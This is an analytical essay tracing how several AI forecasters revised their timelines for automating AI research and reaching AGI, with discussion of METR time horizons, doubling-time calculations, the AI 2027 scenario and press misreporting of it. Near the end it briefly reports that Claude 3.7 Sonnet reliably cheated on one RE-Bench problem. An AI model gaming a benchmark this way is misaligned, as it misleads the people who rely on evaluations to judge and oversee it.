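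Video games offer a more direct test. In 2023 Erdil said he would move substantially towards the others' view if an AI trained on some kinds of game quickly learned to play a completely new kind. In the April 2025 interview, he said AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar new game from the online store Steam. Claude has since finished two Pokémon games, but there are many guides to those online. According to Patel, Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027. If he is already fairly confident of that, his 2040 median should reflect most of the update he said he would make, and a success next year would give him little reason to move it again.

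## Ryan Greenblatt: probabilities raised, lowered and raised again

Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement Cotra relied on in January 2025, has moved his dates both earlier and later, whereas Erdil has only moved his earlier. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

Greenblatt usually forecasts full automation of AI R&D, meaning that an AI company could fire all its human researchers and engineers and slow down by only about 5%. This is a stricter test than Cotra's, which allowed a slowdown of up to a quarter. He uses "by the start of 2029" and "by the end of 2028" interchangeably.

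| When he gave the forecast | Chance by the end of 2028 | Chance by the end of 2032 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% | about 50% | about January 2032 |
| August 2025 | about 15% | about 45% | about January 2034 |
| April 2026 | 26% to just under 30% | not given | early 2031, for a slightly easier milestone |

The first two medians come from a separate note that Greenblatt posted in 2025. He partly worked out the earlier one after the fact, which is probably why it comes a year before the date in the third column.

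### Halfway between Cotra and Kokotajlo

At the time of the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted, Greenblatt's timelines were a bit shorter than Cotra's. In January 2025 he placed himself about halfway between her median wait of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4, in geometric mean:

√(4 × 13) ≈ 7.2 years

The geometric mean of 4 and 13 years is about 7.2 years, which is 1.8 times 4, and 13 is 1.8 times 7.2. The ordinary average would be 8.5 years. The geometric mean suits waiting times better because the difference between 4 and 8 years matters more than the difference between 24 and 28.

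Greenblatt didn't say whether to count from the debate, which gives early 2031, or from January 2025, which gives early 2032. His other forecasts from that month fit the earlier date better. He gave a median of January 2030 for what appears to be AI that speeds up AI research as much as if every employee worked ten times faster. He expected AI that could do virtually all remote work about a year and a half later, around mid-2031.

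Greenblatt gave two reasons for the change. First, benchmark scores had risen faster than he expected, which he explained by referring to Cotra's account. Second, he saw o1 and o3 as evidence that reinforcement learning works at scale and could go much further. Because of this second reason, he would have to reverse more of his revision than Cotra if further reinforcement learning gave smaller gains.

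### Why 2025 might have been much faster

Around the time of the o3 announcement, Greenblatt saw three fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025. First, companies still used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could quickly use many times more. Second, OpenAI seemed to have concentrated on problems that a model answers in one go, such as contest questions, and applying the same training to agents doing real software work might improve them a great deal. Third, some recent large pretraining runs might have disappointed for fairly accidental reasons, in which case the first successful ones could come in 2025.

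Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* describes what this could have looked like by August 2025. METR's 50% time horizon would have reached eight hours, and models would have nearly reached the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified without extra computation and solved perhaps 75–80% of Cybench.

The horizon was about 40 minutes at the start of the year. Reaching eight hours would have taken 3.6 doublings in less than eight months, or one about every two months, compared with the long-run trend of one about every seven months.

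Much of the evidence against this scenario came in before GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat worse at software work than Greenblatt would have expected if the argument were right. Seven months after announcing o3, OpenAI had released nothing substantially better at such work. Greenblatt also came to believe that OpenAI had trained o3 on software engineering more than he had first assumed. This meant that OpenAI had already tried part of the supposedly untapped method, and the gains had not been enormous.

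Shortly before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt published a median forecast of 2 hours 45 minutes for its time horizon. He wrote that a result above six hours would change his mind, because it would mean progress was unusually fast. To get the forecast, he started from METR's figure for o3 at the time, about an hour and a half, doubled it once for the four months between the two releases, and rounded down slightly. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. This is a better test than Ruthenis's claim to have expected o3, because Greenblatt published his threshold in advance.

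### What he changed in August 2025

After GPT-5, Greenblatt roughly halved his estimate of the chance of full automation within three years. He lowered his estimate for the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but his estimate for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

The change was small because progress had still been fast. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. By this measure, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the long-run average. An above-trend year was evidence against some people's view that progress had begun to flatten out soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure on these grounds, but he decided that the absence of a big jump mattered more.

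The 135-day figure depends heavily on o3. Greenblatt dated models by their public release, so o3 counts towards 2025, not 2024. He wrote that the data were consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by progress at roughly the historical rate. A rough check supports this. METR's estimate rose from an hour and a half to 2 hours 17 minutes in just under four months, which is about 0.6 of a doubling and gives a doubling time of about 190 days. But this uses only two models, and METR's estimate for each is uncertain.

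For the next two years, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days, between the 2025 rate and the historical one. He then asked when AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, the level at which he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. If doubling times stay constant, the wait is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

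GPT-5's time horizon at 80% reliability was probably four to six times shorter than at 50%, so 25 minutes is a reasonable starting point. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long. Reaching that takes about 8.65 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that is 1,470 days, or Greenblatt's four years, ending in August 2029.

Starting at 34 minutes instead of 25 shortens the wait by less than three months. The doubling time matters far more, since reducing it from the historical 210 days to 135 shortens the wait from five years to a little over three.

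Greenblatt's median estimate was that automating all research engineering would take around two years after AI could do month-long benchmark tasks, even with AI helping. He allowed roughly another three months to a year and a half for the rest of AI research. Adding these to August 2029 gives a date for full automation between late 2031 and early 2033, somewhat earlier than his median of about January 2034.

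The median total wait is longer than the sum of the median waits for each step because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long. The chance that at least one of them does is larger than the chance for any single step. Greenblatt also expected growth in computing power to start slowing near the end of the four years.

The same steps explain the lower figure for 2029. Reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028 would have required task length to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he thought full automation was unlikely to follow within a year. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route accounts for at most about 12 of the 15 percentage points. The rest presumably comes from breakthroughs, which he thought most of the very early scenarios now required.

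Nearly all of this depends on a single set of tasks, METR's. A LessWrong reader who liked the analysis warned against giving METR's trend too much weight, and Greenblatt doubted that the existing tasks could measure horizons much beyond eight hours. When he wrote about month-long tasks, he meant tasks in a hypothetical extension of METR's set.

In a later note, Greenblatt complained that people thought his timelines had shifted a lot when the change was moderate. He had pushed back his median by about two years, and the date by which he gave full automation a 25% chance by about the same amount. He remained sceptical of much earlier dates. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained why he doubted this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting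 AGI by early 2027?*, published that November.

### The disagreement with Kokotajlo about acceleration

Greenblatt's calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Kokotajlo thought it fairly likely that each doubling would be faster than the last, which forecasters call superexponential growth. The main argument for this is that longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills. Someone who can manage a project for several months can probably manage one for several years, so an AI with those skills might progress very quickly from projects that take months to ones that take years.

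Even slight acceleration makes a big difference. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure). If the first takes 170 days, the 8.65 doublings would take 2.8 years instead of four. After about 4.7 years the horizon would become infinite, meaning that task length no longer limited the AI.

Greenblatt agreed that this would probably matter eventually, but not before AI could do month-long tasks. He gave a 10–15% chance that it would halve the average doubling time by then, and thought Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%. Halving the doubling time would bring month-long tasks forward from August 2029 to August 2027.

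He had three reasons. A constant doubling time still fitted the data well and was the simpler explanation. People seem to keep needing new skills as tasks lengthen, up to a few months, since being good at week-long tasks isn't enough to run a project lasting months. And he expected the task length at which AI becomes fully general to be longer than it is for people.

A commenter on the August post added that reinforcement learning gets harder as tasks get longer. If an AI needs more than two months for a single attempt at an eight-month task, it can hardly learn such tasks fast enough for the horizon to double every two months. AI works faster than people, so the real delay would be shorter, but the problem still grows with the length of the task.

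Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long AI would take to go from doing month-long tasks to doing all research engineering. Greenblatt thought it would more likely than not take over a year, because benchmark tasks are tidier than a company's real work.

### April 2026: very large tasks that are easy to check

By April 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He made most of the change in February and explained it in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering).

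Better models were part of the reason. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations. Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again, which made chance a less likely explanation. He now estimated the doubling time for the whole of 2025 at about 3.5 months (105 days), compared with the 135 days he had calculated in August.

That may be on the fast side. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a LessWrong post from the same spring, gave METR's latest doubling time as 4.3 months. The horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the start of 2025 to 4 hours 49 minutes at the end, which implies nearly the same doubling time. Either way, the doubling time was shorter than the 170 days Greenblatt had expected.

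The larger surprise was that AI systems were completing software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. One example was a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude had written almost entirely by itself.

Greenblatt also tested AI agents himself on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He gave the agents instructions that took him an hour or two to write, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. In one project, the result roughly matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

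The agents could do this because they could check their own progress. An agent first writes a large set of tests, then keeps changing the program to make more of them pass. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Easy checking therefore helps both when a company trains the model and when the model does the work.

Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. He also thought the time horizon on these tasks was already growing superexponentially, because an agent that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. This growth had begun earlier than he expected, so Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth on this kind of task.

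He had two further reasons. He expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, mostly in pretraining. He also thought better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and passes it instructions, could still improve results a lot. He had previously expected AI progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

But most AI research isn't like these projects. The experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to choose which ones to run and interpret the results. Greenblatt thought AI still had poor judgement about such choices, and that this judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. On an AI research problem where the existing solution was already very good, his agents made about as much progress as an expert would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on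 small adjustments because they weren't good at finding new ideas. Doubling his probability therefore seems a rather large change, though fast engineering would still help human researchers try more of their own ideas.

### The objection that large tasks are just many small ones

One reader thought the enormous time horizons were partly a matter of definition. If a program has ready-made tests and an existing version to copy, many people could build it by each working for only a few days. Each person could pick one failing test, fix the problem and leave, and the project would progress steadily without anyone understanding all of it. In this reader's view, a better measure of difficulty is how long each person has to work on the project, which in these cases might be a few days or a week instead of months or years.

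If the agents succeeded mainly because the projects were easy to divide, we shouldn't expect equally good results on research that requires one person to understand the whole problem. The way the agents failed supports the objection, since a huge team working this way would also miss whatever the tests don't cover and leave messy code behind.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but said he wasn't assuming unlimited labour, because he was considering AI budgets between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. He also said that a short horizon means more under the new definition. An AI that could do week-long pieces of a divided project might speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would be much less impressive. AI may also become unusually good at such work, because it can quickly take in notes left by another copy.

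The objection weakens the case for superexponential growth more than the case for shorter timelines. It offers another explanation for the sudden rise from hours to months, but the agents still did the work. The reader who raised it agreed that recent progress pointed to shorter timelines and thought AI might outperform people on all virtual projects in about two to four years.

Another reader thought current AI might find in one year what researchers would otherwise have found in two with the same computing power, but would barely speed up a discovery ten years away. The reader expected a greater effect from the revenue that useful AI brings in, which pays for more computing power.

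### Higher than after o3, but only slightly

The April figure is higher than the 25% Greenblatt gave at the start of 2025, but the comparison depends on the definition. In a footnote, he gave 30% for AI R&D parity, a milestone he took from Cotra. A company reaches parity when losing all its human researchers would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave "perhaps 26%" for full automation in the strict sense.

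On the strict definition, the chance was only one point higher than after o3, but much less time was left. Spread evenly, a 25% chance over four years is about 7% a year, while 26% over two and three-quarter years is about 10% a year. The August forecast comes to about 5% a year. So Greenblatt clearly expected faster progress than he had in January 2025.

His median also ended up earlier than it had been after o3. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he first gave a median of early 2031 for full automation and a 25% chance by mid-2028. After more careful thought, he moved towards slightly longer timelines. In the April post, his median for the easier parity milestone is early 2031. Cotra, who had deferred to him in January 2025, gave a median of early 2030 for a comparable milestone, about a year sooner than his.

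One reader of the comment noticed that the time-horizon trend alone couldn't explain the change. With the 80% horizon doubling every 125 days, AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than in the August calculation, yet the median for full automation had moved by two years or more. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth. Most of the revision therefore came from his judgement about what would happen beyond the existing trend, which is harder to check than the trend itself. He warned that his numbers weren't stable and that he had moderately lengthened his timelines in the week before publishing them.

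### What would shorten his dates again

The same month, Greenblatt said that a large enough productivity gain at Anthropic would move his forecast much further. A document Anthropic had published about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, appeared to report that staff had become four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that if this meant AI helped as much as having every employee work four times faster, his median estimate of the time until AI R&D parity would fall from 5 years to about 2.5. He thought the claim was very unlikely to be true in that sense, and his own estimate was that staff had become about 1.55 times as productive.

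He used a simple formula to convert such a gain into faster AI progress:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ · *L*^0.55 + ⅓

Here *L* is how many times faster employees effectively work. The exponent is below one because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up directly. AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast as without AI help if *L* = 4, but only about 1.2 times as fast with his own estimate of 1.55.

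By August 2026, Greenblatt had privately estimated the gain in AI research labour at 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. That is slightly higher than his April figure but still far below four.

METR's November investigation of Anthropic suggested a much larger effect. Lifland and colleagues calculated from its central estimate, twice the historical rate, that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In Greenblatt's formula, this corresponds to employees working about 3.7 times faster, close to the level he had said would radically shorten his timelines. Counting 2.5 years from October 2026 would move his median for AI R&D parity from early 2031 to spring 2029. He helped Cotra with the modelling for her article on the investigation, but the article's conclusions are hers.

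At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the historical rate, and with AI causing the same share of the speed-up, the formula gives a labour gain of about 1.7. Greenblatt had already estimated that gain, so he would have no reason to change his forecast. Other researchers can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

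## Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland: opposite moves up to April 2025

Greenblatt cited o1 and o3 as reasons for shortening his timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland followed the same results just as closely because they were writing AI 2027. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI moved four years earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved one year later. Neither named o3 as the main cause.

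### The published record

*Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the two forecasters' past median forecasts for AGI. It uses AGI to mean TED-AI, although some of the older figures were for other milestones.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not known |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not known |
| November 2020 | 2030 | not known |
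| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before December | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

They reconstructed part of this list years later from public statements. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure, for instance, comes from a Metaculus forecast that gave a 30% chance by 2040, which the AI Futures Project reads as "maybe" a median of 2070. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, that forecast would imply a median of about 2061. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and his 2023 figure was for the automation of remote jobs. The list also gives two dates for when he joined OpenAI, early 2022 and late 2022.

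Kokotajlo's figures for early 2025 are more reliable than Lifland's because he stated them publicly at the time. The list cites no statement from the time for Lifland's medians after January 2024. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2035, though he thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. The list gives only the month, December 2024, for his move to 2032, so we can't tell whether he moved before or after the o3 announcement.

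### Why Kokotajlo stayed at 2027 and then moved to 2028

Lifland described the thinking behind the 2027 date in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to make progress on a task over a very large number of steps, which requires noticing mistakes and changing approach when something isn't working. Companies had done little training aimed at this ability, so he thought increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark that would saturate later than 2027 if its trend continued.

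In the January 2025 comments on the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo said that AI had improved faster than he expected on tests of agency such as RE-Bench, but that big new base models were arriving more slowly than he expected. There was still no GPT-5, and pretraining seemed to be slowing because developers were running short of data, which he had expected to happen only around GPT-6. He kept his median at 2027.

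He also sketched the timeline he expected. By the end of 2025, AI would do extremely well on RE-Bench and write machine-learning papers by itself, but the papers would often have bugs and almost never be important. Perhaps two years later, AI would be able to do research reliably in practice. On that schedule, AI research would be automated around the end of 2027, so even a short delay would move the date into 2028.

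In February, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. He said he probably found it convincing because events such as the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions. He already knew about the slowdown in January, when he kept his median at 2027, so the change seems to have come more from a new way of thinking about the remaining steps than from new evidence.

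### The benchmarks-and-gaps argument

Lifland outlined the argument on LessWrong when Kaj Sotala asked for the strongest case for very short timelines:

1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland's was AI that makes algorithms improve five times as fast as they would without any AI newer than 2024. He thought this would require automating nearly all research engineering, together with judgement about experiments at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company.
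2. Forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench. He gave this about a 50% chance by the end of 2025.
3. List the gaps between saturating RE-Bench and reaching the endpoint. The main ones were longer tasks, poorer feedback, large codebases, and becoming much cheaper or faster than people.
4. Estimate how long each gap will take to close. Lifland thought AI could plausibly reach the endpoint by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year or so later.

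He was least certain about how quickly AI would close the gaps, because there was little data on most of them.

This argument can move two people in opposite directions. Taken at face value, it suggests AGI by about 2029, later than Kokotajlo's 2027 but much earlier than Lifland's 2035. Someone who expects AGI soon after AI masters the benchmarks has to add time for the gaps, while someone with a median in the mid-2030s may find that the gaps would take less time than that to close. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians shrank from eight years to three. They worked on the same project and found the same argument persuasive, so their revisions aren't independent evidence about AI progress.

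A reader who replied to Lifland's outline thought it would give dates that are too early. AI companies work hard to raise benchmark scores, so abilities that are easy to measure should improve faster than the rest. The gaps are mostly things that are hard to measure, so we can't use the rise in scores to estimate how fast they will close. The reader thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet would easily beat them in a coding competition, but couldn't do their job for even an hour without constant help.

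Another reader objected that RE-Bench tests fairly straightforward engineering and doesn't show whether AI can come up with new concepts. The reader's example was belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities that Judea Pearl came up with in 1982. It could have run on a 1960s computer, so faster engineering probably wouldn't have led to it any sooner. But a researcher who had worked on the method replied that Robert Gallager had already invented it around 1960 to correct errors in transmitted data. Researchers recognised only in 1996 that the two methods were the same. AI might therefore speed up even conceptual research just by connecting already published ideas.

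The first part of Lifland's forecast was probably too optimistic. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which he and Jurkovic wrote with the company FutureSearch for AI 2027, defined saturation as an average score of 1.5. They thought this was about what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The highest known score at the end of 2025 was 1.13.

### Why Lifland moved earlier

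Lifland gave two reasons for moving to 2032 in December 2024. Early versions of the AI 2027 timelines model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed.

By April 2025, the two variants of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something important and other forecasting methods mostly gave later dates. He added a year for AGI to get 2031.

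Lifland had chosen many of the model's inputs himself, so its output wasn't fully independent of his earlier opinions. The output could still surprise him, since it is hard to intuit what a dozen uncertain estimates imply together. But the revision is weaker evidence about AI progress than it would be if the earlier date had come from someone else's measurements. In the AXRP interview, he also mentioned METR's time horizon, published in March 2025, as the most useful trend to extrapolate.

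### How much reasoning models contributed

Reasoning models could still have influenced both forecasters through the benchmarks. On RE-Bench, o1-preview came close to the median expert. METR's time horizon also grew faster once models such as o1 appeared. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* cites a doubling time of 3.5 months from 2024 onwards and uses an estimate of about 4.5 months, well below the long-run figure of seven months. Reasoning models therefore probably contributed to the early dates that the forecasting model produced in April.

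They explain less of Lifland's larger move in December. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, had the highest RE-Bench score at the time, so the record would have been the same without o1-preview. Lifland's outline of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument didn't mention o1 or o3, even though Sotala's question had brought up the excitement about o3.

Kokotajlo may also have expected something like o1 and o3. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that his August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning and inference scaling. In setting his 2027 median, he had already assumed that more training would make AI good at long tasks. If so, o3 mostly confirmed what he believed, and he had little reason to move his date. Ruthenis gave a similar explanation for barely reacting to o3, but Kokotajlo had published a prediction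 in advance. That prediction was about the general direction of progress, though, and doesn't show that he expected o3's particular scores.

Reasoning models may also have affected Kokotajlo's median in January even though it didn't change, since his good and bad surprises roughly cancelled out. Without the better agents, some of which used reasoning training, the slowdown in pretraining might have pushed his date back sooner or further. Reasoning models probably explain some of the shortening in Lifland's timeline and may have limited the lengthening in Kokotajlo's, but we can't tell from the record how large either effect was.

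### Why AI 2027 looked like a shorter forecast

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, about three and a half months after the o3 announcement. In it, AI passes human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Many readers took this as a new, shorter forecast, and they could easily have assumed that reasoning models were the reason for the change.

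But the date was set before o1 came out. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. The team finished a full draft in December and spent the following months revising it. By the time Kokotajlo moved to 2028, shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. So the scenario that made him famous for short timelines came out just after he had lengthened his own.

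Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained this at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. The other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

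The forecasts for a superhuman coder published alongside the story show how the most likely year can be much earlier than the median. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by Schwarz of FutureSearch, gives medians of 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. Yet 2027 was one of the most likely years in all the model-based forecasts.

Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. This puts about 40% of the probability in the four years before his median, or roughly 10% a year, and another 40% in the more than 20 years after it, or less than 2% a year. The most likely year is therefore early, but its probability is still fairly low.

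A reader on the EA Forum thought the team should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, and found it a little disingenuous to use the most likely year (the mode). Someone, apparently Lifland, replied that using the mode is fine if it isn't an extreme date within the forecast and the team is open about it. A story has to be set at some particular time, and an early scenario can be worth planning for even if it is less likely than not. But the team originally chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median, so citing the mode was partly a later justification.

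They could also have been clearer about how their forecasts differed from the story. In the first footnote on the original front page, they explained that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat longer. But the footnote apparently didn't give Kokotajlo's median of 2028, as one of the authors acknowledged in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. The linked timelines forecast didn't include his median either, because Kokotajlo hadn't written that part. He did mention his longer timelines in interviews.

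The title made the confusion worse. The team had considered "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which eventually became an unofficial subtitle, but chose a year because it was more memorable. Some readers later worried that people would dismiss other warnings about AI if nothing dramatic happened in 2027, and one suggested announcing the change as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027". The team shared this worry but was reluctant to rename the scenario just to emphasise something it had been saying from the start.

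On 22 November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its foreword saying that its authors didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year at publication.

### The news coverage in January 2026

In January 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. They were responding to a new timelines model that the AI Futures Project had released in December. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the date for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2030 as the new date for the "doomer scenario".

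The AI Futures Project objected that several of these articles compared different kinds of number. The 2027 date was the old mode, while the new dates came from running the new model with every input set to its median. The result of that run may differ from the median of the model's full forecast. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

Some articles also mixed up the two forecasters. The model's website showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default, and the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The team did explain on the website whose inputs these were, but later changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

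These mistakes made the revision look much bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, whereas going from 2027 to 2034 suggests a seven-year delay. The newspapers were right about the direction, and the change was still substantial.

The Guardian's article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. But it didn't give the old medians, so readers couldn't tell from the article how large the change was.

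The business magazine Inc. made a more basic mistake in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills most people in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030. April was the month the scenario was published, in 2025.

The authors accepted part of the blame for the confusion between modes and medians, because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they said they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, denying that its article contained any mistakes.

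## The AI 2027 timeline models and the revisions that followed them

The AI Futures Project released its first timelines model with AI 2027 in April 2025, in two variants that gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Its second model, the one the newspapers were reacting to, came out that December and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the first had. In November 2026, the project's forecasters expected AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027. The December change came largely from new assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development, and the November change came mostly from a new measurement of that speed-up.

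### Extending the time-horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined a superhuman coder as an AI system whose agents could each finish coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer. Using 5% of its computing power, the company would be able to run 30 of these agents for every research engineer it employs. The agents would have to carry out experiments, but not choose them.

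The first variant extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI reaches this level:

1. Start with the length of task that the best public model completes 80% of the time. This was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years.
3. Choose the current doubling time. Both used a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
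4. Decide whether the doubling time will change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
5. Add about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than the public does.
6. Shorten the wait to allow for AI helping with AI research along the way.

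A computer program drew a value for each uncertain input, calculated a date, and repeated this many times. The published median is the middle of those dates.

Lifland set the required horizon at ten years on METR's scale, even though people do the job in weeks or months. He thought the real work would require a horizon of about six months, as measured by the best engineers with strong incentives. He then multiplied that by about 20 because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its testers are slower than the best engineers.

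A simplified calculation shows how much the doubling time matters. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half of work (250 hours) takes about 10 doublings, and going to ten years of work (20,000 hours) takes about 16.3. The table counts from March 2025 and leaves out the last two steps.

| Required horizon | 7-month doublings | 4-month doublings | 7 months at first, each 10% shorter | 4 months at first, each 10% shorter |
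|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | January 2031 | July 2028 | about January 2029 | May 2027 |
| 10 years of work | September 2034 | August 2030 | December 2029 | December 2027 |

If the doubling time is constant, setting it at four months instead of seven brings the date forward by two and a half to four years. The required horizon also matters a lot, unless the doublings get faster. In the last column, requiring a horizon of ten years instead of a month and a half delays the date by only seven months.

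None of the constant-rate dates is as early as 2027. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a constant trend reaches Lifland's required horizon in April 2031, and an accelerating one reaches it in April 2028. His median for this variant was still 2027, so the last step, in which AI speeds up its own development, must have made the date considerably earlier.

### Where reasoning models entered the calculation

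Reasoning models influenced the forecast mainly through the 4.5-month doubling time, which Lifland and Jurkovic chose as a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster pace since 2024. Without the recent models, they would have had much less reason to choose a doubling time below seven months.

They also cited the recent speed-up as evidence that the doubling time would keep shrinking. The same few models therefore brought the date forward in two ways, by shortening the current doubling time and by raising the chance of further acceleration. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a trend that has sped up once may do so again. But it made the forecast very sensitive to a short stretch of data, which they acknowledged contained few points.

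Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* later compared several curves on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, including METR's time horizon. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

Whether the acceleration will continue is less clear. A reader of the Epoch AI analysis suggested it could be temporary, because companies were rapidly increasing spending on expensive new training methods from a very low base. The reader also noted that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers, so AI speeding up its own development couldn't have caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, likewise predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Lifland and Jurkovic had given such a slowdown only a 10% chance.

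### Benchmarks and gaps

The second variant quantifies the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, starting with a forecast of when AI will saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven problems. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck if it tried often enough, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

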